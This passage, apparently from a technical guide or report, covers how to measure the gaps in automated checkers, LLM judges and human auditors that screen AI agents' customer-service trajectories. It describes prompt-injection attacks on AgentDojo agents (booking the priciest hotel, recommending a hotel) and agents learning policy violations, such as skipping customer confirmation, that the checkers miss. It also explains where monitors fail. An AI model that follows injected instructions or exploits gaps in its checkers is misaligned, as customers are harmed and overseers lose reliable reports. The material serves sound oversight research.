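κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the checker and the auditors kept their overall rates but gave verdicts independently of each other. The checker rejects 6% of trajectories and the auditors find violations in 7.28%, so

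pₑ = 0.06 × 0.0728 + 0.94 × 0.9272 = 0.876

and κ = (0.975 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The checker that passes everything would have a kappa of 0.

Kappa is better than raw agreement, but it can't replace a detection rate because it treats misses and false alarms as interchangeable. A second checker with the numbers of misses and false alarms swapped would catch 540 violations, miss 60 and raise 188 false alarms. Its agreement would again be 97.5% and its kappa 0.80, but it would detect 90% of violations instead of 74%.

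Kappa also changes with how common violations are. If only 1% of trajectories broke the policy, and the first checker kept its detection rate and its false-alarm rate among compliant trajectories, its kappa would drop to about 0.62. If the developer forgot to weight the two samples, kappa would come out at 0.89. A report should give the four counts in the table, along with the detection rate and its interval, so that readers can calculate other statistics.

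Kappa is more useful for comparing two auditors, since neither is the standard for the other. Low agreement between them suggests that the policy or the instructions are unclear, or that an auditor is working carelessly.

### A human review of predicates

Dang and colleagues' review of their contribution-rule checkers is a good example of an audit of predicates. They drew 150 of the 823 at random, with quotas so that small projects and rare kinds of evidence were represented. Two software engineers who had not worked on the checkers reviewed each one independently, without seeing the verdicts of a model that had already reviewed all 823. They answered four questions:

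- Does the code impose the rule as written, neither more strictly nor more loosely?
- Does the precondition select the right cases?
- Does the postcondition report a violation when there is one and stay silent otherwise?
- Is the checker correctly labelled as exact or approximate?

The reviewers then accepted or rejected the checker. Dang and colleagues deliberately left out options such as "needs a small fix", because reviewers who agreed that the code was wrong might still have disagreed about how easy it would be to fix.

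| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 127 | 8 |
| First reviewer rejects | 1 | 14 |

The reviewers agreed on 141 of the 150 verdicts, or 94.0%. Both accepted most of the checkers, so they would have agreed on 78% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.72.

These figures measure how consistent the reviewers were, not how good the checkers were, because reviewers could agree perfectly that half the checkers were wrong. The acceptance rate estimates quality. It was 87.2% after weighting by project size, with a 95% interval from 82.1% to 92.3%. If a checker counts as faithful only when both reviewers accepted it, the rate is 83.7%.

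An acceptance rate of 87.2% implies that about 105 of the 823 checkers are faulty, not that the checkers miss 13% of violations. Six of the reviewers' ten disagreements over the verdict or the first three questions concerned a precondition that selected too many cases, a fault that tends to cause false alarms. Dang and colleagues left the faulty checkers in the released set, so the acceptance rate applies to the set other researchers will use. They note that the reviewers don't maintain the projects, and a maintainer might read some of the rules differently.

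### Judges as substitutes for auditors

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a judge produce most of the labels and ask people to check a sample. Tan and colleagues did this when they estimated that agents exercise 39% to 46% of the instructions in their skills. Two people labelled 359 pairs, each with one constraint and one trajectory, and then a judge (DeepSeek V4 Flash) labelled the same pairs.

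| Who is compared | Did the constraint apply? | Did it apply, and did the agent obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 98.05% (κ = 0.96) | 95.54% (κ = 0.92) |
| The judge and the people | 88.58% (κ = 0.77) | 81.89% (κ = 0.70) |

The two people disagreed about whether the constraint applied on 7 pairs, while the judge disagreed with the human labels on 41. People evidently found the question clear enough, so most of those 41 are probably the judge's mistakes. If they all went in one direction, the measured share of exercised instructions could be off by 11 percentage points, more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the five agents. The check used trajectories from only one agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, so the judge's error rate on the other four is unknown.

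A developer can't safely assume that an accuracy figure from another project applies to their own. The majority label of three judges matched human judgments on 27 of 30 τ³-bench runs, but PROBE's judge matched human judgments in only 39.6% of cases.

#### Why rare violations make a judge's errors worse

The judge from the previous section's example, which detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant trajectories, would flag about 1,090 of the 9,400 trajectories the checker passed here. Counting all of those as violations would put the checker's detection rate at 33% instead of 74%.

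In principle, a developer can correct for this. If the judge flags a share q of the trajectories, detects a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the true share of violations is

(q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 0.116, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the formula gives the correct 2%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the developer used f = 0.09 instead, the formula would give 3.2%, or about 300 missed violations instead of 188. Estimating f to within one percentage point would take roughly 3,500 human labels on compliant trajectories, while 400 labels were enough to produce the original estimate directly. For violations this rare, a judge is much more useful for deciding what auditors should read than for replacing them.

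#### A judge that disagreed with half the verdicts

Yu and colleagues measure violations with hand-written reference rules, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge to check those rules. They drew 80 writes from the airline domain and 80 from the shop domain. In each domain, the rules counted 30 writes as violations and passed the other 50. The judge read the conversation up to each write and gave a verdict without seeing the rules or their results. It judged each write twice, first with the full policy and then with only the clauses that the rules encode.

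The judge agreed with the rules on 50.0% of writes when it had the full policy (κ = −0.01) and 51.6% when it had the encoded clauses (κ = 0.02). On these figures alone, the reference rules look no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the 77 disagreements on the encoded clauses, using the recorded tool results to settle disputed facts where possible.

| Cause of the disagreement | Number |
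|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The judge and the rules read the confirmation clause differently | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The judge made some basic errors. In four cases, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. In seven, it flagged a cabin change because nobody had checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip, although every flight on the reservation was still in the future. It also cleared six violations involving miscalculated baggage charges.

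All three missed violations were in the retail transcripts. In one, the agent sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and in the other two it exchanged an item for the same item. Yu and colleagues added a reference rule for each kind of violation and rescored all the retail transcripts. They found about 40 such violations in the full set, which raised the measured violation rate from 27.7% to 30.8% of writes for the unguarded agent and from 3.3% to 6.9% for the guarded one.

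The judge also helped find clauses that nobody had encoded. It flagged 14 writes under such clauses, including a cancellation for a reason that the insurance doesn't cover. A person should confirm these flags before a developer turns them into new predicates, because the judge was often wrong elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues also showed the judge the 15 cabin changes that their compiled basic-economy rule had wrongly refused in successful runs. The judge accepted three as permitted, which helped expose the faulty rule. But it endorsed one refusal because it shared the rule's misreading of the clause, and it objected to the other 11 changes for unrelated reasons, such as the price.

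### When the labels are wrong

Human auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes also distort the results most among the passed trajectories. If auditors wrongly report a violation in just 1% of compliant trajectories, about four of the eight violations in the worked example aren't real. Removing those four would halve the estimated number of missed violations to 94 and raise the estimated detection rate from 74% to 85%. The protocol therefore has a third person review every reported violation in the passed group, even when both auditors agree. Reviewing eight trajectories adds little time to labelling 600.

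Labelling with a script avoids careless mistakes but can introduce systematic ones. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, wrote short policies for 300 recorded τ-bench conversations and used scripts to decide which conversations broke them. When they audited the results, they found that several labels didn't match the text of the policy:

- A policy restricted the agent to airports that the customer had named. The script counted a booking from JFK as a violation when the customer had said "New York".
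- A policy restricted changes to reservations that the customer had named. The script looked for the six-character reservation code, but customers usually describe the trip instead.
- A policy limited the agent to changing one order. The script counted order numbers that merely appeared in the result of a profile lookup.
- A policy limited the total charged or refunded to $100. The script added up catalogue prices instead of actual payments.

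Another error affected more of the labels. The script matched each tool call to its result by ID, but most of the conversations reuse IDs, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. An independent reimplementation of the rules revealed the error. After Nagarajan and colleagues paired each call with the result that follows it, the number of violations rose by between 1 and 7 for five of the simpler policies and from 64 to 79 for the spending limit. A perfect checker for the spending limit would have appeared to raise at least 15 false alarms when measured against the old labels.

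They corrected the labels without changing the policies or looking at any model's verdicts. Developers should do the same when they find errors in an audit. If someone reviews only the labels that make the checker look bad, the corrections will tend to favour it.

### When auditors disagree about the rule

Two readers can both have the facts right and still interpret the policy differently, so looking more carefully at the record can't settle every disagreement. Of the 43 differences of interpretation that Yu and colleagues found, 24 concerned whether one "yes" from the customer can cover a batch of announced changes, and the other 19 concerned whether the agent has to list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it.

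The choice of reading can change an experiment's conclusion. Yu and colleagues measured how often the retail agent completed its task without breaking any encoded clause, with and without their compiled rules.

| Reading of the confirmation clause | Without the rules | With the rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" for each write | 41.0% | 47.8% | 6.8 points |
| One "yes" for a batch | 47.1% | 47.8% | 0.7 points |

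The rules clearly help under the strict reading, but under the lenient one the gain is well within the range of chance. At the airline, the gain is at least 12 points under either reading, so the dispute doesn't affect the conclusion there.

Even a rule about a single number can leave room for interpretation. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that the data came from a car whose sensor recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. The programmers' interpretations varied widely, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), although speeding seems ideal for a program because liability doesn't depend on the driver's reasons. For example, they had to choose whether to count every sensor reading above the limit as a separate offence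 or a continuous stretch of speeding as one. If a sensor took a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding would be 600 offences under the first interpretation and one under the second.

The confirmation clause raises a similar counting problem. Two programmers could each write a careful predicate for it, one requiring a "yes" for every write and the other for every batch. An auditor who shared the first programmer's reading would rate the first predicate highly and find many gaps in the second.

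When auditors disagree about what the policy means, the developer should take the disputed cases to whoever owns the policy, add the answer to the text, and have the affected trajectories labelled again. A majority vote among auditors isn't a good substitute because it shows what most readers assume, and the business that wrote the policy has to decide what it requires. Until the owner answers, the developer can report the detection rate under each reading.

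Some researchers settle ambiguity with a general rule instead. When two passages in a project's documentation stated the same obligation with different strictness, Dang and colleagues applied the stricter one, since an agent that satisfies it satisfies both. This rule suits customer service less well, because the stricter reading of clause 1 makes the agent interrupt the customer before every change. Nagarajan and colleagues dropped the policies about named airports and named reservations because the wording was ambiguous. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a deployed agent will still encounter the ambiguous clause, so the developer should keep it in the tracing table and mark its meaning as undecided.

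Finding these ambiguities before the audit takes less work, and differential testing can find them by comparing two programmers' versions of the same clauses on recorded conversations. For clause 1, the two versions would have differed on about 104 of the 353 airline writes from the unguarded agent, and the business could have said which reading was correct before anyone trained an agent on the wrong one.

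## Which gaps do all these measurements tend to miss?

The four methods find different gaps, so using all of them will reveal more than using only one. But they often share a list of clauses, a set of records and a simulator, and a fault in any of those can hide a violation from every method. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, combined several checks on 456 recorded telephone-support conversations from τ²-bench. The benchmark's reward failed 231 of them. A program that checked 19 rules from the policy raised the number of flagged conversations to 391, and two further checks raised it to 407. Huang doesn't treat the other 49 as compliant, because each check can find only the kind of failure it looks for.

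### Requirements that no clause states

Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down. In one of Huang's conversations, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data, said there was plenty left, and then charged the customer $2 for another gigabyte. The agent had followed every rule about top-ups by looking up the price, checking the customer's usage and staying under the 2-gigabyte limit. None of the extracted rules made the decision depend on the result of the usage check. A separate check flagged the sale because it allowed a top-up only if the agent had read that the allowance was used up.

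Other requirements follow from two clauses together. Clause 1 of the airline extract requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before cancelling, and clause 2 requires the agent to read the reservation before cancelling. Suppose the customer agrees to cancel, and the agent then reads the reservation, finds that it covers three other passengers, and cancels without mentioning them. Both predicates return true, since the "yes" and the lookup each came before the cancellation. The agent needed to read the reservation before asking for the confirmation to be meaningful, but no row of the tracing table requires that order.

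A clause can also take its content from the user's request. On the AgentDojo security benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues let the agent pick an item by certain criteria the user gave, such as the largest file. In one task, the user wanted the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a price limit for 1 to 5 May. An attacker's hidden instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. The monitor allowed this booking in three runs because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue and no rule checked price limits or ratings.

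Tracing can find such requirements if someone asks what the clauses require in combination, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six clauses to 1,770 for sixty. Planting violations rarely helps, because the developer starts by choosing a clause to break. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that its planted defects provide a ground truth only for the rules its developers had coded. An automated search might produce the violation, but a judge that works through a list of clauses may not recognise it. Human auditors have the best chance, since they may notice that the agent treated a customer badly. But if their form has only one box per clause, they have nowhere to record it. The form should also include a question about conduct that the business would object to but no clause covers.

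### Exceptions and priorities between clauses

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should normally place an order once the customer explicitly confirms it, but here it first has to check the cart for dairy. A developer could write correct predicates for confirmation and for allergies without deciding which takes priority.

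Huang had to make this kind of decision in a formal model where a policy rule can contradict the agent's reason for acting. The model's logic doesn't determine which one takes priority, so Huang added the assumption that the policy rule does.

Tracing should catch exceptions granted near the rule, because the procedure stores that text, but it tends to miss those in another chapter or a separate notice. The row for the general rule looks complete without them. Planted violations usually start from ordinary conversations in which no exception applies. A search that deliberately combines clauses is probably the best way to produce cases where one does, but someone still has to decide the correct outcome. Human auditors could do that, but only for cases in their sample. If one conversation in 500 involves a particular exception, a random sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none.

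### Rules about what the agent says

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor decides whether to allow tool calls, but it doesn't control the agent's final answer. One AgentDojo attack tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which requires no tool call. It succeeded in 36 of the 4,745 attacked runs under their provenance policy, which checks where the values in each call came from. When the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, the attack succeeded in 10 runs, and no other attack had any effect. The benchmark counts this attack as successful if the hotel's name appears anywhere in the answer, which could overstate the problem. But the agent explicitly recommended the hotel in all three answers that Palumbo and colleagues sampled.

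Two of the methods can find this kind of gap easily. The tracing table has an empty row for clause 6, and a few planted recommendations would show that the checker rejects none of them. Developers miss the gap when they remove clauses like this one from the table as uncheckable and plant only altered tool calls. A search that uses the existing predicates as its judge can't find the gap.

A gap is harder to notice when the clause has a predicate but depends partly on what the agent says. The predicate for clause 1 may check for the customer's "yes" but not whether the agent described the change correctly. Human auditors can compare the description with the tool results, but only if they are instructed to. True statements can also mislead. Huang discusses a case in which someone gives an agent only true facts, selected to mislead it, and concludes that none of the methods in the study could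 detect this.

### Facts the record doesn't contain

Suppose two conversations leave identical records, but the agent broke the policy in only one of them. Huang proves that no checker that reads only the record can be right about both. For example, the telephone company's policy forbids restoring a line whose contract has ended. The record shows the end date in the company's database, but not whether that date is correct. At an airline, a supervisor might have approved an exception by phone, which the record wouldn't show. A better judge or a more careful auditor wouldn't help, because they would read the same record.

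Some rules also concern more than one conversation. Even a complete record of a single trajectory can't show whether the agent treats similar customers alike.

Tracing is the best way to find these gaps, as long as someone notes what evidence each clause needs and confirms that the software records it. Planting can also expose a gap if the developer breaks a clause and the edited record is identical to the original. A search only produces more records that lack the same evidence. Auditors can report that a record lacks the evidence to decide, but the developer won't learn this if the form accepts only "obeyed" or "broke".

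The repair can be simple in a simulation, because the program that sets up the task already has the facts. Four of Huang's rules use information, hidden from the agent, about which faults the benchmark introduced.

### Vague terms

A policy might require the agent to make a "reasonable" effort to find another flight before it offers a refund. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that rules written in general language have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* discusses Hart's best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars.

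*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies Hart's distinction between core and penumbra to formalised law used as a reward signal. Calculating a deadline or a tax belongs to the core, and a programmer can usually write a predicate for such cases. If the programmer defines a "reasonable" effort as searching at least three flights, that definition also decides every case in the penumbra, and an agent in training may learn to search exactly three.

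A developer could mark the vague terms while tracing the policy, but the list would never be complete, because a term that seems precise can become unclear when something unexpected happens. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. For example, clause 3 permits a cancellation if the airline cancelled the flight, but it is unclear whether a flight replaced with a bus counts as cancelled.

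Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, argued that a rule's wording can never determine an outcome by itself, and that one also has to consider the rule's purpose. The data top-up supports his point, since the agent followed the wording of every rule and still did something pointless.

Planted violations are usually clear, so a mutation score mostly measures how well the checker handles clear cases. Comparing two judges or two auditors is more useful for finding uncertain cases, because they may disagree on them, but this fails when both make the same assumption. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two remedies borrowed from law. One gives models instructions based on legal principles of interpretation, and the other repeatedly rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed initial promise in making interpretations more consistent, but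 a consistent interpretation can still differ from what the business meant.

### Situations the simulator never produces

Running more simulated conversations won't reveal gaps that appear only in situations the simulator can't produce. For example, it may be unable to simulate a customer who disputes what another agent promised last week, shares an account with a former spouse, or writes while the booking system is down. Planted violations and automated searches have the same limit when they use the simulator's database and tools. Auditors could find these gaps in conversations with real customers, but the company may not have any such conversations until it deploys the agent.

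Tracing gives a partial warning if the table records how often each clause applied. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a broader measure, an estimate of how much real use falls into situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. A developer could apply it to past conversations between customers and human staff, though customers may behave differently with an AI agent.

### Policy text that changes

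Suppose the airline extends the cancellation period in clause 3 from 24 hours to 48, and nobody updates the checker. The checker still rejects the mutant with a 25-hour-old booking, so its mutation score doesn't change, even though the policy now allows that cancellation. A search whose judge uses the old text won't find a disagreement, and auditors with an old copy will agree with the checker.

Tracing can catch this with little effort if each row stores the policy sentence it is based on. After every edit to the policy, a program can list the rows whose sentences have changed and the new sentences that have no row. The program would still miss a change announced outside the policy document, such as a temporary waiver during a storm.

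Changes to the rest of the system matter too. Huang treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment and doesn't assume earlier evidence applies to it.

### When one model does every step

If a developer uses one language model to extract the clauses, write the predicates, generate the tests and judge the results, a misreading can carry over from one step to the next without causing a mismatch that would reveal it, as with ToolGuard's tests. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their translation pipeline, where the same model translates the policy and judges the recorded decisions.

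Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when agents all judge items through the same internal representation, no statistic calculated from their answers alone can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many agents there are.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a related effect in ordinary programming. They had five language models write programs, kept faulty ones, and asked the models to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Prompting the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

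Starting a new conversation therefore helps, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may come from misreadings that the model repeated. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose hard-to-detect faults, so the 25% detection rate doesn't show what share of the misses came from repeated misreadings.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers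 are more tempting than others and people would converge on them too.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Neither study tested how models interpret policies, and both used models that are now old, but they are still good reasons not to treat a second model as an independent reader.

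Agreement between programs can mislead for the same reason. Huang wrote a second implementation of 20 rules, and it gave the same verdict as the first on all 9,120 rule-conversation pairs. Both implementations used the same interpretation of the policy, so their agreement shows only that the code is consistent. Huang also trained a monitor to predict the benchmark's verdicts. It flagged 161 of the 231 failed conversations, but none of the 30 in which the agent restored a line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The benchmark had given full reward to 22 of those 30.

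For a more independent check, a developer can have someone write tests from the policy without seeing the clause list or the code. The policy's owner should also review the clause list, since a misreading there affects everything that follows.

### Estimating how many gaps remain

#### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A developer can do the same with gaps in a checker. Suppose planting violations exposes 12 gaps and an automated search exposes 10, with 6 in common. The search found half of the 12 gaps that planting had found. If the two methods are independent, the search probably found half of all the gaps, so there are about 20:

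N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The methods found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few gaps. If the methods had shared 4 gaps instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 30, with 12 unseen.

The formula can be applied to data from Zhang and colleagues' study, although they didn't use it this way. Two people labelled the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 17 defective conversations, so the annotators would have missed only one between them. But they worked from the same transcripts and codebook. If the codebook left out a kind of defect, both could miss every instance, and the estimate wouldn't change.

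Capture-recapture underestimates the number of gaps when both methods miss the same kinds. Suppose the checker has another 20 gaps involving the agent's messages, which neither method examines. The formula doesn't count these gaps, so it still estimates a total of 20 when there are 40, and the developer expects 4 unseen gaps when there are 24.

The estimate is also too low if some gaps are merely harder to find than others. If two methods each find half of 20 easy gaps and a tenth of 20 hard ones, each finds 12 on average, with 5.2 in common. The formula then gives a total of 28 instead of 40. Chang and Zhang prove that when two methods tend to find the same items, the formula gives only a lower limit on the number they missed.

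The formula can also give too high a total. If one method mostly finds faults in eligibility rules and the other mostly finds faults in confirmation rules, they will find few of the same faults, which raises the estimate. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the estimate only within an area that both methods cover. To estimate the misses without assumptions about how the methods overlap, someone has to examine a random sample of what none of them flagged.

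#### The rule of three

When auditors find no violations in a random sample of n passed trajectories, the upper 95% limit on the violation rate from the previous section is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The limit is the violation rate p at which the chance of finding none, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. For 300 trajectories, it is about 1%, which could still mean 10,000 violations in a training run with a million passed trajectories.

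The rule assumes that the trajectories are independent. In Huang's data, the agent never broke the ban on making more than one tool call per message in 456 conversations, which gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the violation rate if the conversations are independent. But they were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and an agent may behave similarly across attempts at the same task. Counting only the 114 tasks as independent raises the limit to 2.6%.

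The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every violation. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 2%. If they can't recognise some kind of violation at all, because it breaks an unstated requirement or leaves no trace in the record, the 300 clean trajectories place no limit on how often it occurs.

#### Good-Turing

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next conversation will contain a kind of violation nobody has seen yet. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations. Suppose auditors read 500 conversations, with at most one violation in each, and find 30 kinds of violation, 10 of them only once. The estimated chance is then 10/500, or 2%.

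This doesn't show how many kinds remain or how serious they are. The 2% could be one fairly common kind or a hundred rare ones. The 2% also depends on how finely the auditors divide violations into kinds, because a finer division usually produces more kinds that occur only once.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for small samples. A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from 500 conversations is within 23 percentage points of the true value. The estimate is usually much closer, but the developer can't rely on that.

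In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. A developer can check this limit after every conversation and stop testing when it is low enough. The researchers tested it on real sessions with coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 labelled sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. Customer-service agents may have fewer kinds of failure and need fewer conversations, but a few hundred labels probably won't support a strong claim.

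Like the other estimates, Good-Turing misses violations that auditors can't recognise. Auditors count these as compliant conversations, so they never appear as new kinds of violation. Li and colleagues let a cheap automated labeller do part of the work, but they require every real failure to have some chance of receiving a correct label. In software testing, *STADS* (2018) uses Good-Turing to bound the chance that an automated tester has left an error undiscovered, but the bound covers only errors that can be triggered by inputs the tester can generate.

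#### What training does to the estimates

All three estimates describe the agent that produced the sample, and training changes that agent. Suppose the checker misses a violation that occurs in one conversation in 5,000. A sample of 300 conversations has a 94% chance of containing no instance of it, so the auditors will probably report an upper limit of 1%, which is true at the time. If the violation makes success more likely, training will tend to make it more common. If its odds double in each of 12 rounds of training, it will occur in 45% of conversations.

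Li and colleagues note that past observations provide no information about the next one if the probability of a new failure can change arbitrarily. They can correct for a known change in the mix of tasks by giving more weight to tasks that will become more common, but this doesn't correct for a change in how the agent handles the same task. A developer could in principle weight whole trajectories in the same way, but the violation in this example would need a weight of more than 2,000, and weighting wouldn't help if the sample didn't contain the violation. The practical solution is to draw and audit new samples as training proceeds.

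### Giving a known gap to a judge or a person

A program doesn't have to enforce every clause, because the developer can assign a gap listed in the tracing table to a judge or a person. This works well for many rules about what the agent says. A judge that reads the final answer could detect the hotel recommendation on AgentDojo, and a person could decide the few cases that depend on an uncertain term. Assigning gaps this way can't help with a gap that nobody has listed or a fact that is missing from the record.

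The assignment also has to work in practice. Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent already had a judge, as well as an automatic gate that was supposed to block faulty versions. Human review found 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the gate failed none of the conversations. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked 113 of the 114 as problems with brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion.

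A table that listed "judge" beside the confirmation clause would have been misleading for that system. The developer should plant violations of each clause assigned to the judge and confirm that the final reward changes. Some of these tests should contain two violations, because a judge that stops at the first one it finds might not report the second until training has removed the first. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, automated auditors reported exactly one of two planted defects in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting.

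People can't read every conversation in a training run, so a clause that only human auditors check has no effect on most of the rewards. If auditors read 1% of the conversations and the developer subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each violation they find, the average penalty is 0.005 per violation. In the earlier example, skipping confirmation raised the success rate by 0.04, so the agent would still learn to skip it. The auditors would see the violation becoming more common, and the developer could then stop training and write a predicate or add a judge.
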